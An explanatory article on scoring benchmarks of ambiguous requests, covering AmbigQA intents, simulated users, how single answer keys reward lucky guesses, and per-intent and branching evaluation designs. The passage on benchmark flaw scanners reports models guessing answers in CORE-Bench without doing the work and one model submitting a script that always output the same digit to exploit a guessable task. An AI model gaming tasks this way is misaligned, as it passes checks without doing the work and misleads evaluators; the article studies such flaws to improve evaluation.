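# Scoring every possible intent in benchmarks of ambiguous requests

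## What is an ambiguous request, and how does a benchmark test one?

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable meanings that call for different responses. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two correct answers, because Merry Clayton sang on the Rolling Stones' recording and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. A person who asks the question may well have only one version in mind. That meaning is the person's intent, and the wording doesn't reveal it.

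Ambiguous requests are a problem for benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to test and compare AI systems. A benchmark pairs each task with an answer key, which contains the correct answer. If the task requires the system to act, the key contains the correct sequence of actions or the state that should result. A checker, which may be a simple program or another language model, compares the system's response with the key. For Gimme Shelter, whoever builds the benchmark has to choose one of the two names for the key, and a system that gives the other correct name is then marked wrong.

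### Several answers to one question

The example comes from AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020 and that has become the standard material for research on ambiguous questions. Its questions are real Google searches taken from an older benchmark, NQ-Open. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) explains that up to five annotators looked for the answer to each NQ-Open question in Wikipedia. Their answers sometimes differed only in format, and sometimes differed because the annotators had read the question differently.

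AmbigQA made the different readings of a question explicit. Annotators searched for every plausible answer, then rewrote the question once for each, with the fewest changes that would make only that answer fit. The Gimme Shelter item has two question-answer pairs. "Who was the female singer on the recorded version of Gimme Shelter?" goes with Merry Clayton, and "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter on tour?" goes with Lisa Fischer. The dataset has 14,042 questions. At least one annotator judged 7,207 of them ambiguous, and these have 2 to 46 pairs each, according to *ASQA* (2022), a later dataset built on the same pairs.

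The task in 2020 was to produce the whole list of answers. Later researchers used each pair to represent a different user. Zhang and colleagues imagine a group of users who have all typed the same words, each with their own intent and expected answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats every pair as a separate user intent. The test can then also measure whether a particular user got the answer they wanted.

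However, these intents are reconstructions of what a user could have meant. Baan and colleagues point out that nobody can find out afterwards what the user did mean. The annotators also could only record readings for which they found an answer in Wikipedia.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for including a rewrite on the list. It illustrates them with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", whose answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. First, a valid rewrite must have exactly one answer. Second, that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question, which rules out asking who voiced Mowgli in 1967 because that question is about a different character. Third, two rewrites that lead to the same answer count as one. This last condition keeps paraphrases from lengthening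 the list, and it fits the definition of an ambiguous request, in which two meanings matter only if they call for different responses.

### One item from start to finish

If a benchmark runs the Gimme Shelter item the way Baan and colleagues run theirs, it picks one of the two pairs, such as the one about the tour. That pair becomes the hidden intent, which is not shown to the system under test, and Lisa Fischer becomes the answer key.

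The system receives only the original question. It may reply with a clarifying question, which is meant to find out which intent the user has. For example, it may ask whether the user means the studio recording or the live shows. Hiring a person to answer in every run would be slow, so a simulated user answers instead. This is a program, usually a second language model, that is given the hidden intent and plays the part of the person asking. In Baan and colleagues' set-up, it receives the rewritten question about the tour and replies accordingly, or says "I don't know" if the system's question is irrelevant. The simulated user must not reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who use a similar simulated user, count the exchange as a failure if its reply contains the expected answer.

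Now that the user has specified the tour, the system answers "Lisa Fischer". A judge, also a language model, compares this answer with the key and marks it correct. The four messages form the trajectory, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls and actions in one run.

If the system had instead answered "Merry Clayton" straight away, the run would have ended with a fail. If the benchmark had drawn the recording as the hidden intent, the same reply would have passed, but it wouldn't show whether the system knew that a second singer existed. Such a pass is a lucky guess, because the system assumed a meaning without evidence of this user's intent, and that meaning happened to match the answer key.

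Tasks that require action follow the same pattern, but the benchmark has to store more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for a tool-using system as a user's request, a starting state, a set of tools and an expected outcome. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of written instructions to a kitchen robot. In one of them, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a mug", in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one. The full record lists the objects in the kitchen, the two candidate mugs, a version of the instruction that names the ceramic mug, the user's intent, a clarifying question with its answer, and a plan of action.

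The simulated user can be much simpler than a role-playing language model. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming systems, it is a lookup table. Every system that asks about the order of a list gets the same reply, "Sort it descending".

### Three cases that look alike

People use the word "ambiguous" for at least three different situations, and a benchmark has to treat them differently.

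"Gimme Shelter" is a request with several meanings, each of them complete, so a system can choose one and answer it fully and correctly without more information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic ambiguity. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, gives a database example in which a user wants to filter for "countries in the Middle East", but people disagree about which countries those are. Each version of the list gives a query that runs and returns a sensible-looking result.

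The number of meanings a request has can depend on the setting. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous if the room has three cups but not if it has only one. Common sense also rules out some readings. Ivanova and colleagues include instructions to toast bread that do not name an appliance, and they do not want a robot to ask about everything a person would take for granted. The definition includes the word "reasonable" because a reading that hardly anyone would have in mind does not make a request ambiguous.

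An underspecified request, by contrast, lacks information that the system needs to carry it out. One of Pu and colleagues' examples is "Use the latest dataset", which leaves open which dataset to use and where to find it. Elfeki and colleagues include a question about the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database, without defining how short a quick stop is. The threshold could be almost any number of seconds, so there is no short list of possible meanings. *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that operate a phone, stores the user's full requirements separately from the instruction that the system receives, which typically contains only some of them.

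The two cases overlap. The coffee instruction also leaves out a detail, but with two mugs in the kitchen, there are only two possible intents. A benchmark can test every intent if someone can list them all. Otherwise, it can still hide one specific value and check whether the system asks for it, but this doesn't cover everything users might mean.

Deleting part of an instruction does not always make it underspecified. Pu and colleagues, who create underspecified tasks by deleting parts of complete ones, found two kinds of exception. In some cases, systems reliably work out the missing part on their own. In others, the shortened instruction is a clear request for something else. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a request for all users. The wording alone does not show which of these has happened, so Pu and colleagues run systems on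 each shortened task several times and compare the final states.

The remaining case is a request with one clear goal and many ways to reach it. "Cook something delicious" does not say what to cook, but the person will be happy with a soup or a curry, and as Ivanova and colleagues note, the robot does not necessarily have to consult anyone. A useful test is whether the same person would be satisfied with either response. The answers "Merry Clayton" and "Lisa Fischer" fail this test because each is right for one person and wrong for the other.

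Benchmarks can also mis-score requests that have only one intent. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review runs from four benchmarks of tool use, and some systems had done what the user wanted but were still marked as failing. Some checkers required an exact match with the stored end state, including punctuation and details unrelated to the request. Others had what the researchers call trajectory lock-in, where the score depends on following one stored path. A more tolerant checker would fix these faults, but a longer list of intents would not, because each request has only one.

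### What a system can do, and what the benchmark must store

A system that receives the Gimme Shelter question can assume a meaning and answer, ask for clarification, give several answers, or decline to answer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the first three as alternative strategies and none as always best. A list of answers is tiresome on a small screen or when read aloud, and a user may only want a good guess when the stakes are low. Baan and colleagues add declining, for questions the system does not know the answer to.

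A benchmark needs only the answer key for the hidden intent to mark an assumed meaning right or wrong, so this option is easy to test. To measure how well the same answer would have served a user with a different intent, the benchmark needs a key for every intent on the list.

The simplest way to score a system's decision to ask a clarifying question is to label each task by whether it calls for one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details such as colour and material from half of its shopping tasks, records which half, and scores each system's decision to ask against that record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar principle to its office tasks, where the correct response to an ambiguous request is to ask and not to act.

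A label of this sort doesn't show whether the question was any good. "Could you tell me more?" and "The recording or the tour?" are both questions, but only the second is sure to reveal which singer the user means. To detect the difference, the benchmark needs a simulated user who can reply and an answer key for what follows. It can also store the feature that distinguishes the intents, as *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does. If a request could refer to a male or a female contestant, the paper's record lists gender as the distinguishing variable, along with its value under each intent. A program then checks whether the system's question, however phrased, asks about that variable.

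To score a response that gives several answers, a checker needs the full list of intents and their answers so that it can detect what is missing. *ASQA* requires a paragraph that covers every reading of a question, and it excludes 417 questions with more than six readings because no coherent paragraph could cover them all. Berant and colleagues instead pass the response to the simulated user, which has the hidden intent and returns the part of the response that fits it as the final answer.

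Declining is hard to score because there is no answer to compare with anything. Baan and colleagues leave declined questions out of the accuracy figure. That rule alone would reward a system for declining everything difficult, so they also check how often the same model gets the declined questions right when it simply answers. If it usually gets them right, it had no good reason to decline.

When a benchmark stores one answer key for a request with several meanings, a system can pass by assuming the stored meaning without detecting the ambiguity. It then gets the same score as a system that asked for clarification. Per-intent scoring exposes such guesses by testing and scoring the request once for each listed intent, but it requires extra runs, a sound list of intents and a sensible way of combining the results.

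## Why does a single answer key reward guessing?

Suppose a system never asks a clarifying question. It receives a request with several possible intents, assumes one of them and answers. Its expected score against a single answer key depends on three probabilities for each intent i:

- qᵢ, the probability that the key holds intent i
- gᵢ, the probability that the system assumes intent i
- cᵢ, the probability that the system carries out intent i correctly once it has assumed it

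The system can't see the key, so its assumption and the choice of key are independent, and the probability of passing by way of intent i is the product of the three. A wrong assumption adds nothing, because two intents by definition call for different responses. The expected score is therefore the sum over all intents:

score = Σ qᵢgᵢcᵢ

If a system knows both singers in the Gimme Shelter question, c₁ and c₂ are both 1. If the benchmark draws the key at random, each q is ½ and the score is ½g₁ + ½g₂. The system always assumes one meaning or the other, so g₁ + g₂ = 1 and it scores 50% whichever it assumes. If the designers instead always store the popular meaning, say the recording, a system that always assumes the recording scores 100% without ever detecting an ambiguity.

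A system that instead asks which version the user means would score 95% with either kind of key, if the exchange fails in 5% of runs because the question is unclear or the simulated user misreads it. It would beat the guesser by 45 points when the key is random but lose by 5 points when the key always holds the popular meaning, even though it would serve nearly every user and the guesser would serve only those who mean the recording. In a benchmark without a simulated user, it would score far worse because a clarifying question contains no answer to check against the key.

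Most real cases probably lie between these two. If the key holds the popular meaning 70% of the time, a system that always assumes that meaning scores 70%. A system that guesses each meaning as often as the key holds it scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If a system never asks for clarification, tuning it on such a benchmark will therefore push it towards one fixed reading of each request. Whether assuming the common meaning is skill rather than luck depends on what is known about real users. If execution is imperfect, the best meaning to assume is the one with the highest product qᵢcᵢ, which may just be the easier one. With a random key, a system that gets the recording right 90% of the time and the tour 50% of the time scores 45% by always assuming the recording and 25% by always assuming the tour.

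### How far luck moves the score

A guesser scores 50% on average when the key is random, but individual scores vary. Each request is a coin flip with a variance of ¼, so over 100 requests the number of passes has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The guesser's score falls between 45% and 55% about 73% of the time.

This is enough to reorder similar systems. Suppose a second system asks a good question on 6 of the 100 requests and guesses on the other 94. It is the better system, with an expected score of 53%. But if the benchmark draws keys separately for the two systems, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the pure guesser scores higher roughly three times in ten.

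Designers can also draw the keys once and publish them with the benchmark. Two systems that assume the same meaning for every request then get identical scores, which removes one source of noise. But if they assume different meanings on half of the 100 requests, exactly one of them scores a point on each of those 50, and the standard deviation of the difference is again about 7 points. Running the systems again doesn't help, because a system that always makes the same assumption gets the same lucky passes each time, so its score looks stable.

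Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of a leading score comes from luck in which tasks a benchmark includes. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which they compared 173 models. They estimated that the top score was overstated by 0.9 percentage points, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores also selects for good luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. On a benchmark of 500 ambiguous requests with two intents each and random keys, the choice of keys alone would give the guesser's score a standard deviation of 2.2 points, well above that median rise.

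### Random keys on real questions

Baan and colleagues' experiment with AmbigQA comes close to the random-key case. They used 1,832 questions from the development set, of which 58.5% are ambiguous, with an average of 3.17 intents per ambiguous question. Six language models answered each question directly, with no follow-up exchange to clarify it. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions.

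A judge model then scored every answer in two ways. For the one-intent score, it compared the answer with the key for one randomly chosen intent. For the any-intent score, it accepted an answer that fitted at least one listed intent. Baan and colleagues also repeated the test with AmbigQA's disambiguated question for the chosen intent, so the models no longer had to guess what the user meant. All figures are percentages of questions.

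| Model | One-intent, original question | One-intent, disambiguated question | Any-intent, original question | Any-intent, disambiguated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 44.8 | 41.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 59.2 | 55.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

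Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on the original questions rises from 59.1% to 75.6% when a correct answer for any listed intent counts. In the terms of the formula, the any-intent score is Σ gᵢcᵢ, so the gap between the two scores is Σ (1 − qᵢ)gᵢcᵢ. This is the share of responses that were right for the meaning the model assumed but were marked wrong because the key held a different one. The gap ranges from 7.7 points for OLMo3-7B to 16.5 for Gemini. Unambiguous questions have only one answer and can't contribute to it, so Gemini's 16.5 points correspond to about 28 of every 100 ambiguous questions. The random choice of intents explains very little of the gap, because with about 1,070 ambiguous questions it gives each model's one-intent score a standard deviation of less than one point.

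The gap doesn't include lucky guesses, which are counted in the 59.1% along with correct answers to unambiguous questions and can't be separated using the table. A rough estimate assumes that each answer fits exactly one of three equally likely intents. The key would then match one answer in three, so one would pass by luck for every two sound answers that fail. Gemini's 28 failures per 100 ambiguous questions would imply about 14 lucky passes, or more if most of the failures are on questions with only two intents.

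The disambiguated questions come closer than the gap to measuring how much a clarifying question would help, and they show much smaller gains. Gemini rises by 9.6 points to 68.7%, OLMo2-13B by 4.3 and Qwen3-8B by only 0.6, although Qwen3-8B had a gap of 10.1 points between its one-intent and any-intent scores. Baan and colleagues attribute the small gains to missing knowledge. A model that never learned who sang on the tour can't answer that question, however clearly the user asks it. Even Gemini fails on 31.3% of questions when the intended meaning is spelled out, so a low one-intent score alone is not evidence of guessing.

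A less expected result in the last column of the table is that every model's any-intent score falls when the question becomes more specific. This is probably because models tend to choose a meaning they can answer when the question allows several, as in the example of the recording and the tour, and the rewritten question removes that choice. On the disambiguated questions, the any-intent score is also 4.7 to 6.6 points higher than the one-intent score, so models sometimes answer a reading that the question has ruled out. Baan and colleagues suspect that a model can favour one reading so strongly that the added words have no effect, perhaps because the model lacks the facts for the other readings.

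The six models rank in the same order by one-intent score and any-intent score on the original questions. However, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B are only 0.8 points apart on the one-intent score, so another random draw of intents could well have reversed them.

### Keys that follow a convention

In many benchmarks, the person who writes an item also writes its one answer, using whichever reading seemed natural, rather than drawing the key at random. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) examines the effects of this practice in BIRD and Spider, two standard benchmarks for systems that translate questions into SQL database queries. Both store one reference query per question.

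If two superheroes tie for the greatest height, a query for "Who is the tallest superhero?" can return one of them or both. When the wording doesn't settle the matter, the reference queries written by BIRD's and Spider's own authors return a single row in over 90% of cases. For questions that Spider imported from two older datasets, Geo and Restaurants, the references return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. Counting questions show a similar split, because a query can count every matching row or count each distinct person or account once. BIRD's references mostly count rows, while those imported from three other datasets never do so in 39 ambiguous cases.

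This is close to the case in which the key always holds the same meaning, except that the favoured meaning depends on who wrote the question. A system that follows BIRD's convention passes on BIRD but fails on the imported questions in Spider, even when the wording and the system's understanding of it are the same. Each group of question writers also uses the same convention in its training and test data. Developers often show a system examples from a benchmark's training set, and Xu, Lin and Ma point out that these examples can lead the system to follow the convention in its answers. Its score then rises because it has learned which meaning the key usually holds, though it may be no better at noticing ambiguity. The benchmark also gives it no credit for telling the user that a question is ambiguous.

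Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation here than in AmbigQA. Xu, Lin and Ma wrote 204 sets of requests on real databases. Each set has one open request and two specific ones that spell out its two readings. The four models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, answered the specific requests correctly in 80–98% of sets. In the formula, cᵢ is therefore close to 1, so the score on the open requests depends mostly on whether the system happens to choose the same reading as whoever wrote the key.

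### Rating benchmarks for how easily a system can guess

Guessing is also a problem for benchmarks whose requests are clear. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmarks in which a system acts over many steps. Under this checklist, the stored answer should be too complex to guess, and random guessing should rarely succeed. The checklist also covers trivial end states, which are a problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a run passes if the database stays unchanged. A program that does nothing therefore passes those tasks, which gives it a higher score on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o.

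Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, turned parts of this checklist into instructions for language models that read the transcripts of benchmark runs. They call these models scanners. There is one for guessing and one for each of three other flaws: access to the correct answer, broken tools, and unclear requirements for the format of an answer. The guessing scanner rates each transcript from 0 to 3:

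| Rating | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task or the range of possible answers makes a successful guess extremely unlikely |
| 1 | A guess could succeed in principle, but the expected pass rate is low, for example under 10% |
| 2 | A blind guess, or one informed by superficial clues, would pass at a meaningful rate, for example 10% or more |
| 3 | The task meets the criterion for 2, and the transcript clearly shows the system guessing or inferring its way to the answer instead of doing the task |

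The clearest problems were in CORE-Bench, where a system has to rerun the code of published research and report particular results. Some questions ask for a label, an axis or a colour in a plot and have only a few plausible answers. Some models reported a p-value as "<0.05", which is common in scientific papers, without completing the task. In another example from the grading instructions, a model that couldn't read a plot guessed Colombia after finding that the data covered only two countries.

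Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did much better, since nearly all the scanners' warnings about guessing there were mistaken. One task appeared guessable because its output is a single digit from 0 to 9, so a blind guess has a 10% chance of being right. One model tried to exploit this with a script that always returned the same number, but it failed.

Human graders checked 79 of the 256 test transcripts that the guessing scanners had rated. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Mohl and colleagues estimate that the scanner based on GPT-5.4 found 93% of the transcripts that people would rate 2 or 3, and that 38% of its warnings were false alarms. The scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 44%. A person still has to check the warnings, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a transcript contains no guessing unless the scanner's detection rate is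 known.

By the 10% criterion, an ambiguous request with two intents and a random key is very easy to guess, since a system passes half the time. Yet a scanner might well rate the Gimme Shelter item 0, because the answer is a person's name, "Merry Clayton", which a system is unlikely to produce by chance. The system guesses the meaning of the request and may then search properly for the singer, so the transcript of a lucky guess can look just like that of a competent run. Recognising the lucky guess requires knowing that the request had a second meaning. The scanner for answer formats comes closer, because it is instructed to look for wording with several valid interpretations, including informal terms such as "average" or "duplicates". But it is meant to find unclear instructions that could make correct work fail, and a lucky guess passes.

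### What a pass says about the next user

If a system sorts one list correctly, it will probably sort the next one correctly too. A lucky guess about what a user means doesn't support the same prediction. A system that always takes "Gimme Shelter" to mean the recording will satisfy a user who means the recording but fail one who means the tour.

The total has a similar weakness. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about Gimme Shelter mean the recording and 40% mean the tour. A system that always assumes the recording answers 60% of them correctly. Its benchmark score is 100% if the key always holds the recording, 50% on average if the key is random, and 0% if the key always holds the tour. None of these scores matches the 60% that users would experience, because the benchmark weights each intent by qᵢ instead of by the share of users who mean it. A system that asks, understands the reply and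 knows both answers scores the same under any weighting.

It is also hard to predict which meaning a system will assume. Xu, Lin and Ma examined models' answers to 61 of their request sets about ties and counting. When a model's main answer matched one of the two readings, it matched the benchmark authors' usual reading in 76–91% of cases, depending on the model. On BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, the preference reversed, with 90 answers matching the other reading and 37 matching the reference. Someone who had seen only the first result would have expected these models to do well on BIRD's open questions.

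### Sound responses that fail

Scoring against a single key also produces the opposite error, in which a system loses credit for assuming a reasonable meaning other than the key's. Xu, Lin and Ma measured this on 79 BIRD questions after two of them had confirmed that both readings of each were valid. The four models they tested gave 236 answers that were wrong under BIRD's key, and 99 of these were correct under the other reading. Accepting both readings raises accuracy from 25% to 57%. These figures don't describe BIRD as a whole, because the researchers selected questions where the choice of reading changes the answer. However, about one in ten of BIRD's development questions is of this kind.

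Some of the rejected answers look better than the reference. For a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner bank called AB, the reference returns 2,260 because it counts every matching row, but counting each account only once gives 55.

Baan and colleagues found a similar case while checking their judge model on 30 answers. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key gave the name of the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model under test replied that the boy and girl have no names, making clear that it meant the characters. Baan and colleagues consider this the much more obvious reading. The judge ignored the key and marked the answer correct, and they had to count this as its only error in the sample. A judge that followed its instructions would have marked a sound answer wrong. A real user could have seen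 which question the model had answered and asked again.

Benchmarks that score actions have related faults. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in which the editors revised 102 tasks. In 75 of them, the tests enforced details that the task never specified, such as strings, orderings or boundary behaviour. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 5 of the 23 failures it audited in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, were acceptable runs that the checker had rejected. A task that doesn't specify an ordering can be ambiguous if one user would want the list ascending and another descending.

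For tasks that change a system's state, Zhu and colleagues recommend a key that includes every end state a successful run could reach. This works when the same user would be happy with any of them. For an ambiguous request, a key that accepts every intent's answer no longer marks sound responses wrong, but it also passes every correctly executed guess. On the Gimme Shelter question, a system that always says "Merry Clayton" would score 100%, up from 50% with random keys, even though the user who meant the tour would still get the wrong singer.

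## How does a benchmark score each intent separately?

Per-intent scoring keeps the answer keys apart by giving each run one hidden intent and one key. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the intents that are reasonable for this request in this setting.
2. For each intent, store an answer key and the facts that the simulated user needs in order to reply to questions.
3. Run the system once per intent. Change only the hidden intent, and keep the wording of the request, the starting state, the tools and the settings the same.
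4. If the system asks a clarifying question, let the simulated user reply from the hidden intent of that run.
5. Check the result against the key for that intent and no other.
6. Keep the results grouped by request, so that it is clear which of its intents passed.

The Gimme Shelter question needs two runs, one for each version the user might mean. A system passes only one run if it always assumes the user means the recording, but passes both if it asks which version they mean and knows both singers.

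The list of intents in step 1 depends on what the system can find out for itself. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On tasks that call for clarification, a model called Terra reached the correct final state in 23 of 28 runs. Reviewers read the record of each successful run up to the moment the agent chose an item, and in 20 of the 23, at least two items still fitted the request. A second run, with another of those items as the hidden intent, would show whether Terra picks the same item whatever the user wants. But if the images had already identified the item, the list should contain only that intent.

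Step 3 makes the runs comparable. Ta and colleagues' benchmark, RegretBench, fixes the simulated user's personality, the maximum length of the conversation, the number of repeats and the random seed. Runs are harder to make comparable in live phone apps. *AmbiBench* points out that feeds and advertisements change from one run to the next. If the second run starts from a different page, a failure may have nothing to do with the intent.

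A benchmark that scores only one target can miss large failures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested robot-control models that act on camera images and a written instruction. The researchers changed only the object named in the instruction and left the scene the same. The models completed the new task in 0–11.5% of runs and completed the original task instead in 69.5–95.3%. These instructions were clear, so the models failed at something more basic than recognizing ambiguity. A test that scored only the original task would still have given most of them high scores.

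For step 5, the checker must be given the intent it is judging the answer against. The judge in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) receives the ambiguous question and one interpretation of it, then rates the answer from 0 to 10 under that interpretation, giving 0 to an answer that would perfectly suit a user who meant something else.

### Separate runs and branching runs

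In the simplest design, the system receives the request in a fully separate run for each intent, so a request with four intents needs four complete conversations.

In a branching design, the system gives its first response only once. If that response is a clarifying question, the benchmark copies the conversation once per intent and continues each copy with the reply of a user who has that intent. The copies can share a first response because the system isn't given the intent, so the runs don't differ until the user replies. If the first response is a direct answer, the benchmark compares it with the answer key for every intent.

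Branching requires fewer responses from the system than separate runs do. The AmbigQA test set that Zhang and colleagues used has 1,960 questions and about 5,100 intents. If a system always asks one question and then answers, separate runs require about 10,200 responses and branching requires about 7,100. If it always answers directly, separate runs require about 5,100 and branching requires 1,960. The simulated user writes the same number of replies in either design.

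For a system that acts, the benchmark must copy the system's environment as well as the conversation. An agent may have opened programs or changed files before it asks its question, and every branch has to continue from that exact state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in checking the end of one computer session several times. Restoring a saved copy of the virtual machine takes time and storage, while repeating the agent's actions doesn't reliably lead to the same state. Separate runs avoid this problem because they only need the starting state.

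The two designs also differ in whether a system can pass both meanings by luck. Suppose a system guesses between two meanings at random and never asks. In two separate runs, it passes both a quarter of the time, because it may guess the recording in the first run and the tour in the second. In a branching test, it can never pass both, because it gives one answer, which can match only one of the two keys.

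On the other hand, branches share the fate of the question they start from. Suppose a system asks a clear question 80% of the time and otherwise asks a useless one and then fails. The request has two intents, and the system always succeeds after a clear question. These are the chances of each result:

| Design | Both intents pass | One passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 64% | 32% | 4% |
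| Branching | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The expected share of intents passed is 80% in both designs, but its standard deviation is 28 percentage points with separate runs and 40 with branching. Two branches of one conversation therefore provide less information about this system than two separate runs, and a margin of error that counts every branch as an independent test will be too small. Repeating the whole branching test with a new first response each time reduces the noise but loses some of what branching saves.

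A benchmark can also branch from a stored conversation, so that every system continues from the same point. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) does this to test programs that simulate users. It uses only conversations in which each of six intents is a possible next move. Every program writes the next message for all six intents in all 48 conversations, which makes 288 messages per program. The paper then counts the conversations in which a program got at least four, at least five or all six intents right. A program that writes much the same message whatever its assigned intent might still get one in six right but could never get all six.

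### One question, k users

Zhang, Knox and Choi's 2024 test is an early example of branching. Each question represents k simulated users who type the same words, each with their own expected answer. The system under test responds once. If the response is a clarifying question, GPT-4 writes a reply for each user. The system then gives k final answers, each based on the original question, the clarifying question and one user's reply. If GPT-4 finds that the clarifying question gives a user no suitable way to reply, the test counts that user's answer as wrong.

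They score the answers with F1, a measure that combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of the submitted answers that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the expected answers that the system gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a question has four users, and a system asks for clarification and then answers three of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are all ¾. A system that asks gives one answer per user, so its F1 on a question equals the share of users it served. If a system instead gives everyone the same answer, its F1 can be higher than that share. When the answer is correct for only one of the four users, precision is 1 and recall is ¼, so F1 is 0.4 even though the share served is 0.25.

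The test set contains 788 unambiguous questions with one answer each and 1,172 ambiguous questions with an average of 3.7. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of three small language models, Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, to behave in different ways:

- Some versions always answered directly. They gave either their single preferred answer or several sampled ones.
- Others always asked a clarifying question first. One of these had only learned from example questions written by GPT-4.
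- Two further versions that always asked also learned from comparisons between candidate questions. In the first, a separate model rated each question without seeing what came of it. In the second, the researchers simulated all k users and preferred the question after which most of them got the right answer.
- A last version could choose between asking and answering, and it also learned from simulated outcomes.

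The table gives F1 in percent, with unambiguous questions first and ambiguous ones second.

| Version | Llama2 | Llama3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, one answer | 25.4 / 16.8 | 31.2 / 19.2 | 26.1 / 16.8 |
| Answers directly, sampled answers | 25.0 / 17.2 | 28.2 / 20.2 | 23.7 / 17.9 |
| Always asks, examples only | 31.0 / 21.6 | 37.6 / 26.5 | 35.7 / 23.6 |
| Always asks, questions rated without outcomes | 31.0 / 25.7 | 36.2 / 26.7 | 33.9 / 25.7 |
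| Always asks, questions compared by outcomes | 38.3 / 28.2 | 42.9 / 31.7 | 40.7 / 28.6 |
| Asks or answers, compared by outcomes | 28.9 / 21.1 | 35.2 / 25.1 | 28.2 / 22.2 |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that comparing clarifying questions by their outcomes raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over rating them without outcomes, across the whole test set. This suggests that a clarifying question's value is easier to judge after several different users have replied to it. The version that could choose whether to ask did so for 56–61% of user questions. It scored lower than the best version that always asked, but needed fewer exchanges.

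Recovered intents don't explain the whole gain from asking. On ambiguous questions, the best version that always asked beat sampled direct answers by about 11 points. On unambiguous questions, where there is no second intent to recover, it beat the single direct answer by 12 to 15 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the correct answer in general. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 is given the expected answer when it writes the user's reply. The rules exclude replies that contain the answer, but a reply could still include a useful hint.

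The comparison also favours direct answers. To produce several direct answers, the researchers sampled 20 from the model and submitted the k most frequent, where k was the number of answers in the key, which a real system wouldn't know. More importantly, the scorer did not check which direct answer was for which user, whereas a system that asked a clarifying question had to give each user the answer that user expected.

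On the Gimme Shelter question, a system that submits "Merry Clayton" and "Lisa Fischer" without asking scores 100%. A system that asks a question but mixes up the replies scores 0% with the same two names, because it answers "Lisa Fischer" to the user who means the recording and "Merry Clayton" to the other user. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set a stricter standard for asking because they wanted systems that identify what each user means and answer accordingly.

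The uneven rule can't explain why the systems that ask scored higher, since it works against them. But it does mean that the 17.2% for Llama2's sampled answers is not the share of users who would have been satisfied. A fairer test would compare one direct answer with what each of the k users expected. Zhang and colleagues do this when they label their training data. "Merry Clayton" then scores ½, and a question that leads to the right answer for both users scores 1. If asking and answering score the same, as they do when there is only one answer and the model already knows it, they label answering directly as the better choice.

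### Several routes to one goal, and several goals

A factual question usually has a short answer, so the answer key for each intent is short too. A task that requires action can have many correct solutions, which makes it easy to confuse two reasons why trajectories differ. Some trajectories are different ways to give one user what they want, and any of them should pass. Others serve users who want different things, and these need separate tests.

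*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) tests systems that create calendar events with four required fields: date, start time, duration and attendees. A simulated user has a set of private facts and answers only what the system asks. One request is for a half-hour meeting with Jack at 11:30 on 17 February 2026, which fills all four fields. If the user's address book contained both a Jack Chen and a Jack Osei, the request would have two possible intents.

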